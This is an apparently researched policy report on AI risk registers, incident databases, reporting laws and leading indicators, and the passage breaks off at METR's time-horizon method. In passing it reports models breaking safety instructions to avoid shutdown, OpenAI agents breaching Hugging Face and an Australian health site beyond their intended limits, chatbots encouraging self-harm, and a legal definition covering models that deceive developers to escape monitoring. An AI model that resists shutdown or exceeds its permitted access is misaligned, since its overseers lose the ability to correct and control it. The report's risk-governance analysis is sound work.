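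Present harms can also leave a society less able to cope with other threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push states towards weapons that would. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen concentrate on AI's effects on power and on the reliability of information. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the two sides reached a deal. A state that depends on a company's services may find it equally hard to regulate that company's AI.

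A risk factor can make a catastrophe more likely without making the event that triggers it more likely. Suppose a dangerous event has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and institutions contain it four times out of five. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If disinformation and distrust reduce the institutions' success rate to three times out of five, the chance doubles to 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

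Nobody knows the real figures. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis with a map of possible causes, and they deliberately leave out the ways AI could improve a society's response. Their idea resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, except that a risk factor can raise the danger from a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as from AI. The idea is easy to misuse because almost any harm weakens society a little. An entry that relies on this connection should therefore include which response would suffer and how anyone could tell.

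### Replacing the near-term and long-term labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI would have to be, when its effects would arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. A risk register with one column for "near-term or long-term" would hide most of this detail. The table applies the four dimensions to some familiar risks.

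| Risk | AI it requires | When the harm arrives | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Today's | Now | Well documented | Grave for each victim |
| Dependence on AI companions | Today's | Now for individuals, over years for a population | Documented cases, unknown wider effect | From distress to death, with an unknown effect on society |
| AI help in making a pathogen | Today's, or slightly better | At any time | Disputed | Possibly millions of deaths |
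| Takeover by an AI system | More capable than today's | Unknown | Disputed | Possibly human extinction |

Neither label fits dependence on companions, and the pathogen risk is extreme and uncertain but not far off. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, points out that the labels also encourage people to overlook what lies between them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an article from the University of Cambridge, recommends studying effects 5 to 15 years away, which are close enough to prepare for and may not yet be entrenched. Because AI hacking became real so soon after it was forecast, a government might apply the same idea to the next one to five years.

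### Backing one measure for different reasons

Officials who can't agree on which risks matter most may still agree on what to do. Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law, in which the parties adopt a particular measure without reconciling their reasons for it. This makes sense when the problem is urgent and the disagreement won't end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the classic example, since governments with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights.

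Stix and Maas use the history of other technologies to argue that experts lose influence when they quarrel in public. A bitter dispute over nanotechnology in 2003 reduced the subject to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. However, Stix and Maas selected only a handful of cases, and the treaty had other causes, such as the cost of the arms race.

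For AI, they suggest four areas of possible agreement: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people's autonomy from systems that steer their behaviour. On autonomy, one person may object to companies manipulating customers today, while another fears that a future government could make its values permanent. Both can support the same limits on manipulative design.

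Stix and Maas name three weaknesses of agreements whose parties never examined their reasons for agreeing. Without knowing those reasons, nobody can tell which new fact will end the agreement. A quick deal can also cut off a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Finally, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything.

Mandatory incident reporting is a good test of whether governments can track immediate and long-term risks together. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about runaway AI can both support it, but they will disagree about what should be reported. The first wants thousands of reports from employers, banks and hospitals, while the second wants a few detailed reports from inside the leading laboratories, including near misses that harmed nobody. The law can require both, but if the office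 can afford only ten investigators, the two will argue again over which reports the investigators should read.

The method fails when the two concerns call for opposite measures. Someone who fears that a few companies will hold too much power may want anyone to be able to download powerful models for free, while someone who fears engineered pandemics may want to forbid this. No measure serves both concerns in that case, so a minister has to choose between them.

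A register can make these agreements more durable with little extra work. Beside each measure, officials record each party's reason for supporting it and the finding that would change that party's mind. The parties don't have to accept each other's reasons, but everyone can see when a party is about to withdraw its support.

### What 272 experts thought in 2025

Another way to choose which risks to track is to ask many experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 categories of risk, and for each category they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of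 harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

They did this for two scenarios, one with no additional safeguards and one in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

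| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

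The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards, and at 5% or more for all 24 even with them. Environmental harm and unemployment stayed above 10% with safeguards. Combining these figures would be a mistake because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but the experts gave no such estimate.

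The order of the top five means very little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points. The experts also disagreed most about the worst outcomes. When all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% picked it. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that the experts reacted to prominent risks outside their own field.

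The word "catastrophic" here covers losses that build up over time as well as sudden disasters. One expert wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed that level because they cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. The panel may also overestimate the risks, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to worry about it, and each expert rated only risks in their own areas. In research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

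The panel was small for some risks, with 34 experts on environmental harm. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Kenya's AI strategy treats foreign control of the country's data as a governance problem. A Kenyan risk register that copied the panel's ranking might rank this problem far too low.

The study is therefore better for finding omissions than for setting priorities. An official can go through the 24 categories, add risks particular to the country, and ask why any are missing from the government's list. A risk deserves an entry if somebody can describe how the harm would happen and if some finding about it would change what the government does. Following Price, officials should demand less evidence before adding a risk that could do more damage. Comparing the entries is a separate task that requires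 more than a survey.

### The fields of a register entry

Seven fields give an entry enough detail for a new official to take it over without asking the previous one what it meant.

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Pathway to harm | Each step from the use of AI to the damage, marked as documented or hypothetical |
| Who is affected | The groups at risk, including people who never use the system |
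| Present evidence | The best evidence with its date, and the best evidence against |
| Leading indicator | A measurement that changes before the harm it warns of occurs |
| Reversibility | What people could undo, how quickly and at what cost |
| Owner | One named official with the power to obtain data and start a response |
| Review date | A fixed date, and the events that would bring it forward |

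The pathway is the most useful field for linking present and future harms because writing it out shows where the evidence stops. Officials tend to fill the indicator field with a total, such as the number of deaths, which only records what has already gone wrong. The reversibility field matters because it determines how risky it is to wait for better evidence.

One person should own each risk. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave general-purpose developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. The people harmed therefore usually can't prevent the harm. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many people share responsibility, it can happen that nobody takes it. To complete the entry, officials decide what level of the indicator should trigger a response, then add the planned response.

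### A full entry: AI companions and dependence

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to for company, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI. Many people also use general chatbots like ChatGPT this way. The entry below is what an imaginary country's register might contain in December 2026. The indicator, owner and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pathway to harm | 1. A lonely or distressed person confides in a chatbot. 2. It is always available and tends to agree, so the person uses it more. 3. The person sees fewer people and leaves more decisions to the chatbot. 4. Many people do the same, and friendships and clubs thin out even for those who don't use one. 5. A few companies' models steer choices across the population, and people who depend on them oppose limits. Steps 1 and 2 have documented cases. Steps 3 to 5 are hypotheses. |
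| Who is affected | Now: users in distress, especially teenagers, and their families. Later: the whole population, including non-users. |
| Present evidence | The UN panel links flattering chatbots to severe mental health incidents and deaths. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching records for 2025 and two for 2024. Against: no measured loss of autonomy in any population, and experts ranked overreliance 20th of 24 risks by severity. |
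| Leading indicator | The share of people aged 13 to 25 who would take a serious personal problem to a chatbot before any person, from a survey that follows the same people each year. Also the share of users who have tried to cut down and failed. |
| Reversibility | Deaths: none. Individual dependence: possibly good, but untested. Population: probably slow, if a generation has had less practice at friendship and at making decisions. |
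| Owner | The chief medical officer, with a legal power to obtain usage data from companies. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if an inquest names a chatbot or a large company makes its companion markedly more lifelike. |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026). They set out to count the conversations in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They then used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports.

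The two records for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase must come from the composite accounts, so it mostly reflects a company's disclosure and isn't evidence that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous.

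Even a perfect count of incidents would need to be compared with the number of conversations. The UN panel reports that about one chatbot conversation in four concerns health or wellness. Yet as of May 2026, American regulators had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A few recorded deaths among more than a billion weekly users could mean that harm is rare, or that families and coroners rarely learn what someone typed. Chatbots might also have saved people by telling them to call for help, and incident databases would not include those cases.

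Suicide counts would not reveal the later harm, because someone could be content with an AI companion and still have stopped making any decisions alone. The indicator therefore tracks where people turn first, which could change years before anyone found a measurable loss of autonomy.

Whether the present harm and the later one belong in the same entry depends on step 3. Even if heavy users are lonelier than other people, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot. Following the same people over time would show which came first. A trial that asked a random half of a group of willing heavy users to stop for two months could give better evidence. If those who stopped saw no more of their friends and made no more decisions alone than those who continued, step 3 would look doubtful. The owner could then remove the later steps and keep the entry for users at risk of suicide, who need protection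 whatever happens to society as a whole.

Step 5 depends on how many companies supply the companions. Suppose one million of a country's 20 million voters regularly ask the same model for political advice. An update that changed the minds of a tenth of them would move 100,000 votes, or 0.5% of the electorate, in one direction at once. If they used 20 unrelated models, the shifts would partly cancel out. A government could therefore reduce the later risk by keeping the market varied, but that wouldn't help a teenager who already depends on a companion.

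This is also a promising subject for an incompletely theorized agreement. A children's doctor and someone who fears the gradual loss of human control could both support a rule that AI companions must not discourage users from leaving a conversation. They would probably disagree about adults who are happy with their companions, because the doctor might see no reason to intervene.

### Risks that need separate entries

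Some risks have no known link between a present form and a later one, and inventing a link would make the register worse. An engineered pandemic, for example, has no mild version that occurs every month. Present models may already make one possible, but ten years of scam reports would not help predict when it might happen. Its entry has to rely on tests of what models can do and evidence about who might want to use them to cause a pandemic.

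Sexual deepfakes and biased hiring software belong on the register because they do serious damage now. Nobody has shown that either is an early stage of a catastrophe, and the argument that they count as risk factors because they erode trust is weak. If officials had to link every present harm to a future disaster before registering it, they would soon be inventing the links.

The link between immediate and long-term risks is contested for loss of control over AI systems. The UN panel reports that models have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted outside the intended limits of a laboratory exercise. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour leads towards a takeover by a far more capable system. The current behaviour and the possible takeover should have separate entries that refer to each other,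 so that officials can act on today's agents without first settling that disagreement.

The possible suffering of AI systems also needs its own entry if a government decides to track it. Saeri and colleagues included it in their survey, but their scale measured harm to people and institutions, and the experts couldn't agree on how to apply it to AI suffering. Saeri and colleagues caution that the low rating doesn't mean experts consider the risk unimportant.

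## Recording harms that are already happening

Most public evidence about present AI harms comes from collections of AI incidents, in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some collections also include near misses. A risk register can draw on these records, but the officials who keep it need to know which harms are likely to be missing from them.

### How an incident gets into a record

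If a credit-scoring program marks down everyone from certain postcodes, a rejected applicant sees only a refusal and may never learn that a program made the decision. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each filter passed half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

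A chatbot's shocking answer in English is likely to be recorded if it goes viral and draws an apology from the chatbot's maker, while biased credit scoring in a country with few journalists may never be detected. Detection is difficult even for companies watching their own products. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

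The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, depends on contributors who send in reports, mostly news articles. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then checks that the report describes a specific event and an identifiable AI system, and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. Failures confined to tests don't normally qualify, and neither do forecasts.

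Near misses qualify only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the editor can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually won't record one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that work.

The editor then classifies the incident by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, and searches for duplicates. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates a month later, the notice belongs to the existing incident. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm is a "variant". Before publishing, the editor checks the date, the sources and the wording. The database records public allegations without ruling on them, so a published claim may be unconfirmed.

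### Three public collections

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial service that groups news articles about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, write the summaries and look for similar entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, but doesn't collect reports itself.

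| Collection | Source of reports | Who decides what to include | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors, who mostly send news articles | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automated feed of world news | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | That database's editors | No separate collection of incidents |

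*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, or about 1.6 a day, from May to July. The total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose by about 1,306, or 23 a day, between mid-September and 10 November.

However, the OECD isn't finding fourteen times as much harm, because its monitor also counts hazards and can list the same event more than once. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in mid-2026, more than a third of its entries were hazards. Those listed on 10 November included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about American chatbot users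 and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The AI Incident Database has cleaner entries but depends on a small group of people, with 123 named contributors having supplied 84% of its submissions by mid-2026. If several of them lost interest in one type of harm, it might seem to decline even if it hadn't. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented, and that a country with no records may still have had incidents.

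Using language models to classify incidents makes large collections easier to search, but experts disagree about the classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents. Agreement between the experts' severity ratings was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint verdicts at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result still needs checking on new ones.

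Officials could use the OECD monitor to notice a new kind of harm quickly and the AI Incident Database to find out what happened. Neither can show how common the harm is.

### What companies must report by law

Companies know about failures that never reach a journalist, so reporting laws could fill some of the gaps. The table lists the main duties in the EU and California as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | Status |
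|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
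| California's frontier AI act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies since January 2026 |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone the duty to report such incidents for general-purpose models, but it did postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, whose incidents are covered by Article 73. Lawyers may disagree about whether Article 73 formally applies already, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from those requirements. A government planning its data collection shouldn't rely on reports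 from hiring or credit-scoring companies before December 2027.

Three of the four parts of California's definition require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York will use the same definition from 1 January 2027.

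The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting requirement is. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control part doesn't apply because nobody was killed or injured. The break-in would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth part describes. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to tell the state.

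Others may not be able to learn from the reports that authorities do receive. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different bodies with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that California doesn't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, they found no AI-specific reporting duty in force anywhere else. Australia may introduce one. According to an OECD entry from November, an OpenAI agent breached a health department website there in June, and the prime minister has since announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reporting.

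### Why counts are not rates

Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% year over year. According to the OECD monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI became more dangerous, because the number of reports depends on how often a use causes harm, how many uses there are, and what share of harms people report. The number of uses is called exposure, and its unit can be miles, conversations or decisions.

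Suppose that reports of harm from an AI product rise from 100 to 150 in a year while its uses rise from 1 million to 3 million. The total number of harms is the number of reports divided by the share of harms that are reported, and the rate of harm per use is that total divided by the number of uses.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if 10% of harms are reported | Year 2, if 20% are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
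| Reports | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Harms per million uses | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

Suppose AI use triples in a year and reports of harm rise from 100 to 150. Whether total harm rose or fell depends on what share of harms people reported each year. If they reported 10% in both years, total harm rose by half, from 1,000 to 1,500, while the rate per use fell by half. If reporting improved from 10% to 20%, total harm fell by a quarter, to 750, and the rate fell by three quarters. If reporting dropped from 10% to 5%, total harm tripled to 3,000 and the rate didn't change.

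A new reporting law makes this problem worse at first, because it raises the share of harms reported. Officials who introduce one should expect the count to jump, and could survey victims before and after to estimate how much of the jump is a real increase in harm. They also need both the total, which victims and hospitals have to deal with, and the rate, which shows whether the product is getting safer.

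### Six phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies have long had to act on incomplete counts of disease. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply these agencies' methods to AI. They correct the dates of incidents for late reporting, divide incident counts by exposure and adjust for media attention, using Google searches as a measure where necessary. Experts then decide which of six phases a type of harm has reached.

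| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and rare for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
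| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. During the first two phases, a government may only need to monitor the harm, but rapid expansion and unmitigated endemic harm call for immediate investigation. An office with few investigators can use the phases to decide which harms to investigate first, even when it can't calculate an exact risk.

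### Driverless cars, where exposure is known

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on driverless cars because California collects unusually good data. Companies testing these cars on public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers could compare these reports with the 75 driverless-car incidents that the AI Incident Database listed between July 2014 and February 2025.

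The monthly counts from the two sources were barely correlated (0.12) over the period both covered, and allowing for late news reports didn't make the correlation statistically significant. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source separately, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. The news-based record also missed shifts in the official data in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. This is strong evidence against letting a program assign phases from news reports alone.

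The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than worse driving. But the drop in the rate wasn't statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with no change in safety.

The paper's alternative is expert judgement. The researchers read the incident reports, leaving out Teslas because they had human supervision, and identified the arrival of Waymo in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Measured risk was highest between the last two events. However, the researchers assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the changes they identified were in the amount of driving. They also didn't try the method on an independent panel.

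Because Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, it can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If those drivers would have had 300 such crashes (an invented figure), Waymo would have had 54. Chance alone could plausibly have moved that number by about 15 either way, but the reduction would still be between 77% and 87%, too large for chance to explain.

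The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because it depends on how Waymo matched roads, hours and weather, and on how many minor injuries human drivers never report. If the correct human figure were 200 instead of 300, Waymo would still be much safer, with a 73% reduction, but independent researchers should be able to check the comparison.

Even 270 million miles is too few to judge whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over that distance. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would have a 7% chance of having none.

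Injury rates also leave out near misses. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after several cars entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so this doesn't affect its injury rate. The episode still matters because cars running the same software can fail together, a risk that average injuries over past miles don't show.

### Deepfakes, where exposure is missing

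Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a substitute, the number of stars programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. They used it to adjust a count of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted count had already jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied their main assumptions.

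Stars are a poor measure of exposure, though, because programmers may star projects they never use, and a nudification app with a million customers may have no stars. The adjusted series therefore shows how reporting changed relative to programmers' interest, and doesn't measure harm per deepfake.

The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The paper's six-phase rules put deepfakes in the "endemic, mitigated" phase. The researchers instead chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure reduced the underlying risk. That is reasonable, but a government that ties spending to phases should record who made such a choice and why.

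The comparison with cars is more useful for deciding what to do. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company stopped its driverless testing immediately, and regulators knew which company to contact. Deepfake software, by contrast, had spread to thousands of copies before any authority could act. Abraham and colleagues found a drop in the adjusted risk after TikTok changed its policy in 2020, but no clear benefit from broad measures such as the EU AI Act. Few incidents had been recorded in 2020, so the drop is weak evidence that the policy worked. It still makes sense to look for a platform or payment company that can block many deepfakes at once.

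Careless statements about such trends spread quickly. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A later post by the database explained that scams are common in its records partly because news outlets cover them so often.

### Classifying a trend from two years of data

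The six phases require a long series of data, which most AI harms don't have. Mengesha and colleagues offer a simpler method that compares two periods. An analyst writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and assigns one of four labels:

- Escalating: exposure and harm per use are both rising.
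- Mitigating: exposure is rising but harm per use is falling.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling but harm per use is rising.
- Receding: both are falling.

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst says so and leaves the trend unclassified.

Their main example is the question about American chatbot users and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues inferred that the default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025 and about 8% by the last quarter of that year. They applied these figures to all American chatbot users.

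On this estimate, conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The label is "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. A minister who saw only the label could easily think the problem was shrinking.

Mengesha and colleagues give the label a weight of 59%, against 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no classification, based on rough guesses about the uncertainty. A greater weakness is that the evidence of improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. If other companies' chatbots improved less, harm per conversation also fell by less. An authority with the power to obtain conversation data from several companies could determine whether this happened, though privacy rules would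 have to limit what it saw.

The method fails for deliberate attacks such as deepfake scams, because criminals don't disclose how many they attempt and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left deepfake scams and cyberattacks unclassified, which is more useful to officials than guessing at a trend.

### Unsettled questions about incidents

Better data won't help much if two offices count incidents differently. Suppose a faulty update to a hiring program rejects 40,000 qualified people at 200 employers. An office could record one incident, 200 or 40,000. Sidhu and colleagues listed this counting question among the open problems in July 2026. A practical answer is to record one event and give the numbers of employers and people affected separately, so others can recount it their way.

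Definitions also differ on whether an incident has to cause harm. The OECD and EU definitions require it, while the AI Incident Database accepts near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries study near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Near misses are valuable because they're usually more common than disasters and nobody gets hurt. But companies may hide them if reporting them can lead to fines. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose them voluntarily.

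People also disagree about what a report is for. Under the European Commission's templates, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in a later report. The OECD's framework calls for much more detail at the start. The Commission's approach is better for a two-day deadline, because a company that has just discovered a failure seldom knows the cause. It works only if the authority insists on the later report.

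Incident categories gradually become outdated. A list of technologies written before large language models would put most of today's incidents under "other", but changing the list breaks comparisons with earlier years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database when it updates its method, which is the right solution if someone has kept the original reports. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open who should watch for incidents when the signs are spread across a model's developer, a cloud provider and the company selling the final product.

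### Harms that never become incidents

Some harms go unreported because the people affected don't notice them. The UN panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A tutoring version that gave hints and guided students' reasoning improved practice performance by 127% and reduced the harm to later results. No student would have filed an incident report, because the chatbot seemed to be helping, so it took an experiment with a comparison group to find the harm.

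Employment is similar. When the airline Qantas cut 850 jobs and outsourced the work in a plan that included AI, the OECD monitor recorded an incident. But if a firm doesn't hire three graduates next year, there is no event to record, and the graduates can't know that they would have got the jobs. The UN panel also warns that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Adding up news reports would therefore miss some of AI's effect on jobs and include some layoffs that AI didn't cause.

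Statistics on AI's effect on employment seem to conflict so far. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. The UN panel contrasts this decline with Danish data that show near-zero effects on hours, wages or hiring.

A relative fall in employment can be much larger than the share of jobs that disappear. If employment fell from 100 to 93.5 in the exposed group and rose from 100 to 110 in the comparison group, the relative fall would be 15%, because 93.5 divided by 110 is 0.85. The exposed group would have lost only 6.5% of its jobs.

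The two findings could also both be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation and lost 15% of them, total employment there would fall by only 1.2%, which a study of the whole workforce might not detect. The results may also differ because Danish firms use AI differently or the Danish labour market adjusts differently. The American fall may also have a cause other than AI, such as higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom in technology companies.

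Settling the question would take monthly records that link each worker's age, occupation, hours and pay to an employer, and to when that employer adopted AI and how heavily it uses it. Both countries would need to use the same age groups and definition of an exposed occupation. The records should count new hires and vacancies as well as layoffs, because firms can shrink a junior workforce just by not replacing people who leave.

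With these data, researchers could compare young workers in the same occupation at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. If AI is responsible, hiring should usually fall after adoption, and fall further at firms that use AI more. If interest rates are responsible, hiring should fall about as much at similar firms without AI. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to cut staff, and other firms may hire the people they turn away. Tracking the young workers would show whether they found other jobs and what those jobs paid.

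The UN panel says national statistical systems need updating for this purpose and need access to AI developers' data, with privacy protections. Measuring the effect on employment requires both sources, because developers can see which occupations use their products and for which tasks, while statistical offices can see who has a job. An office that starts collecting adoption dates only after youth unemployment has risen will have no record of what hiring looked like before.

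## Detecting dangers before they cause harm

Incident databases record harm that has already happened, so they will not give advance warning of a first engineered pandemic or a first AI system that escapes human control. Governments that want earlier notice have to rely on leading indicators. In 2026 these include tests of what models can do, the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, measures of how much AI research AI now does, and forecasts. None of these indicators measures harm directly, so officials need to know how each figure is produced and which conclusions it supports.

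### How METR derives a time horizon

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including things its developer doesn't want anyone to do with it. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's task time horizon, which compares models with people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times with a set of software tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

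P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

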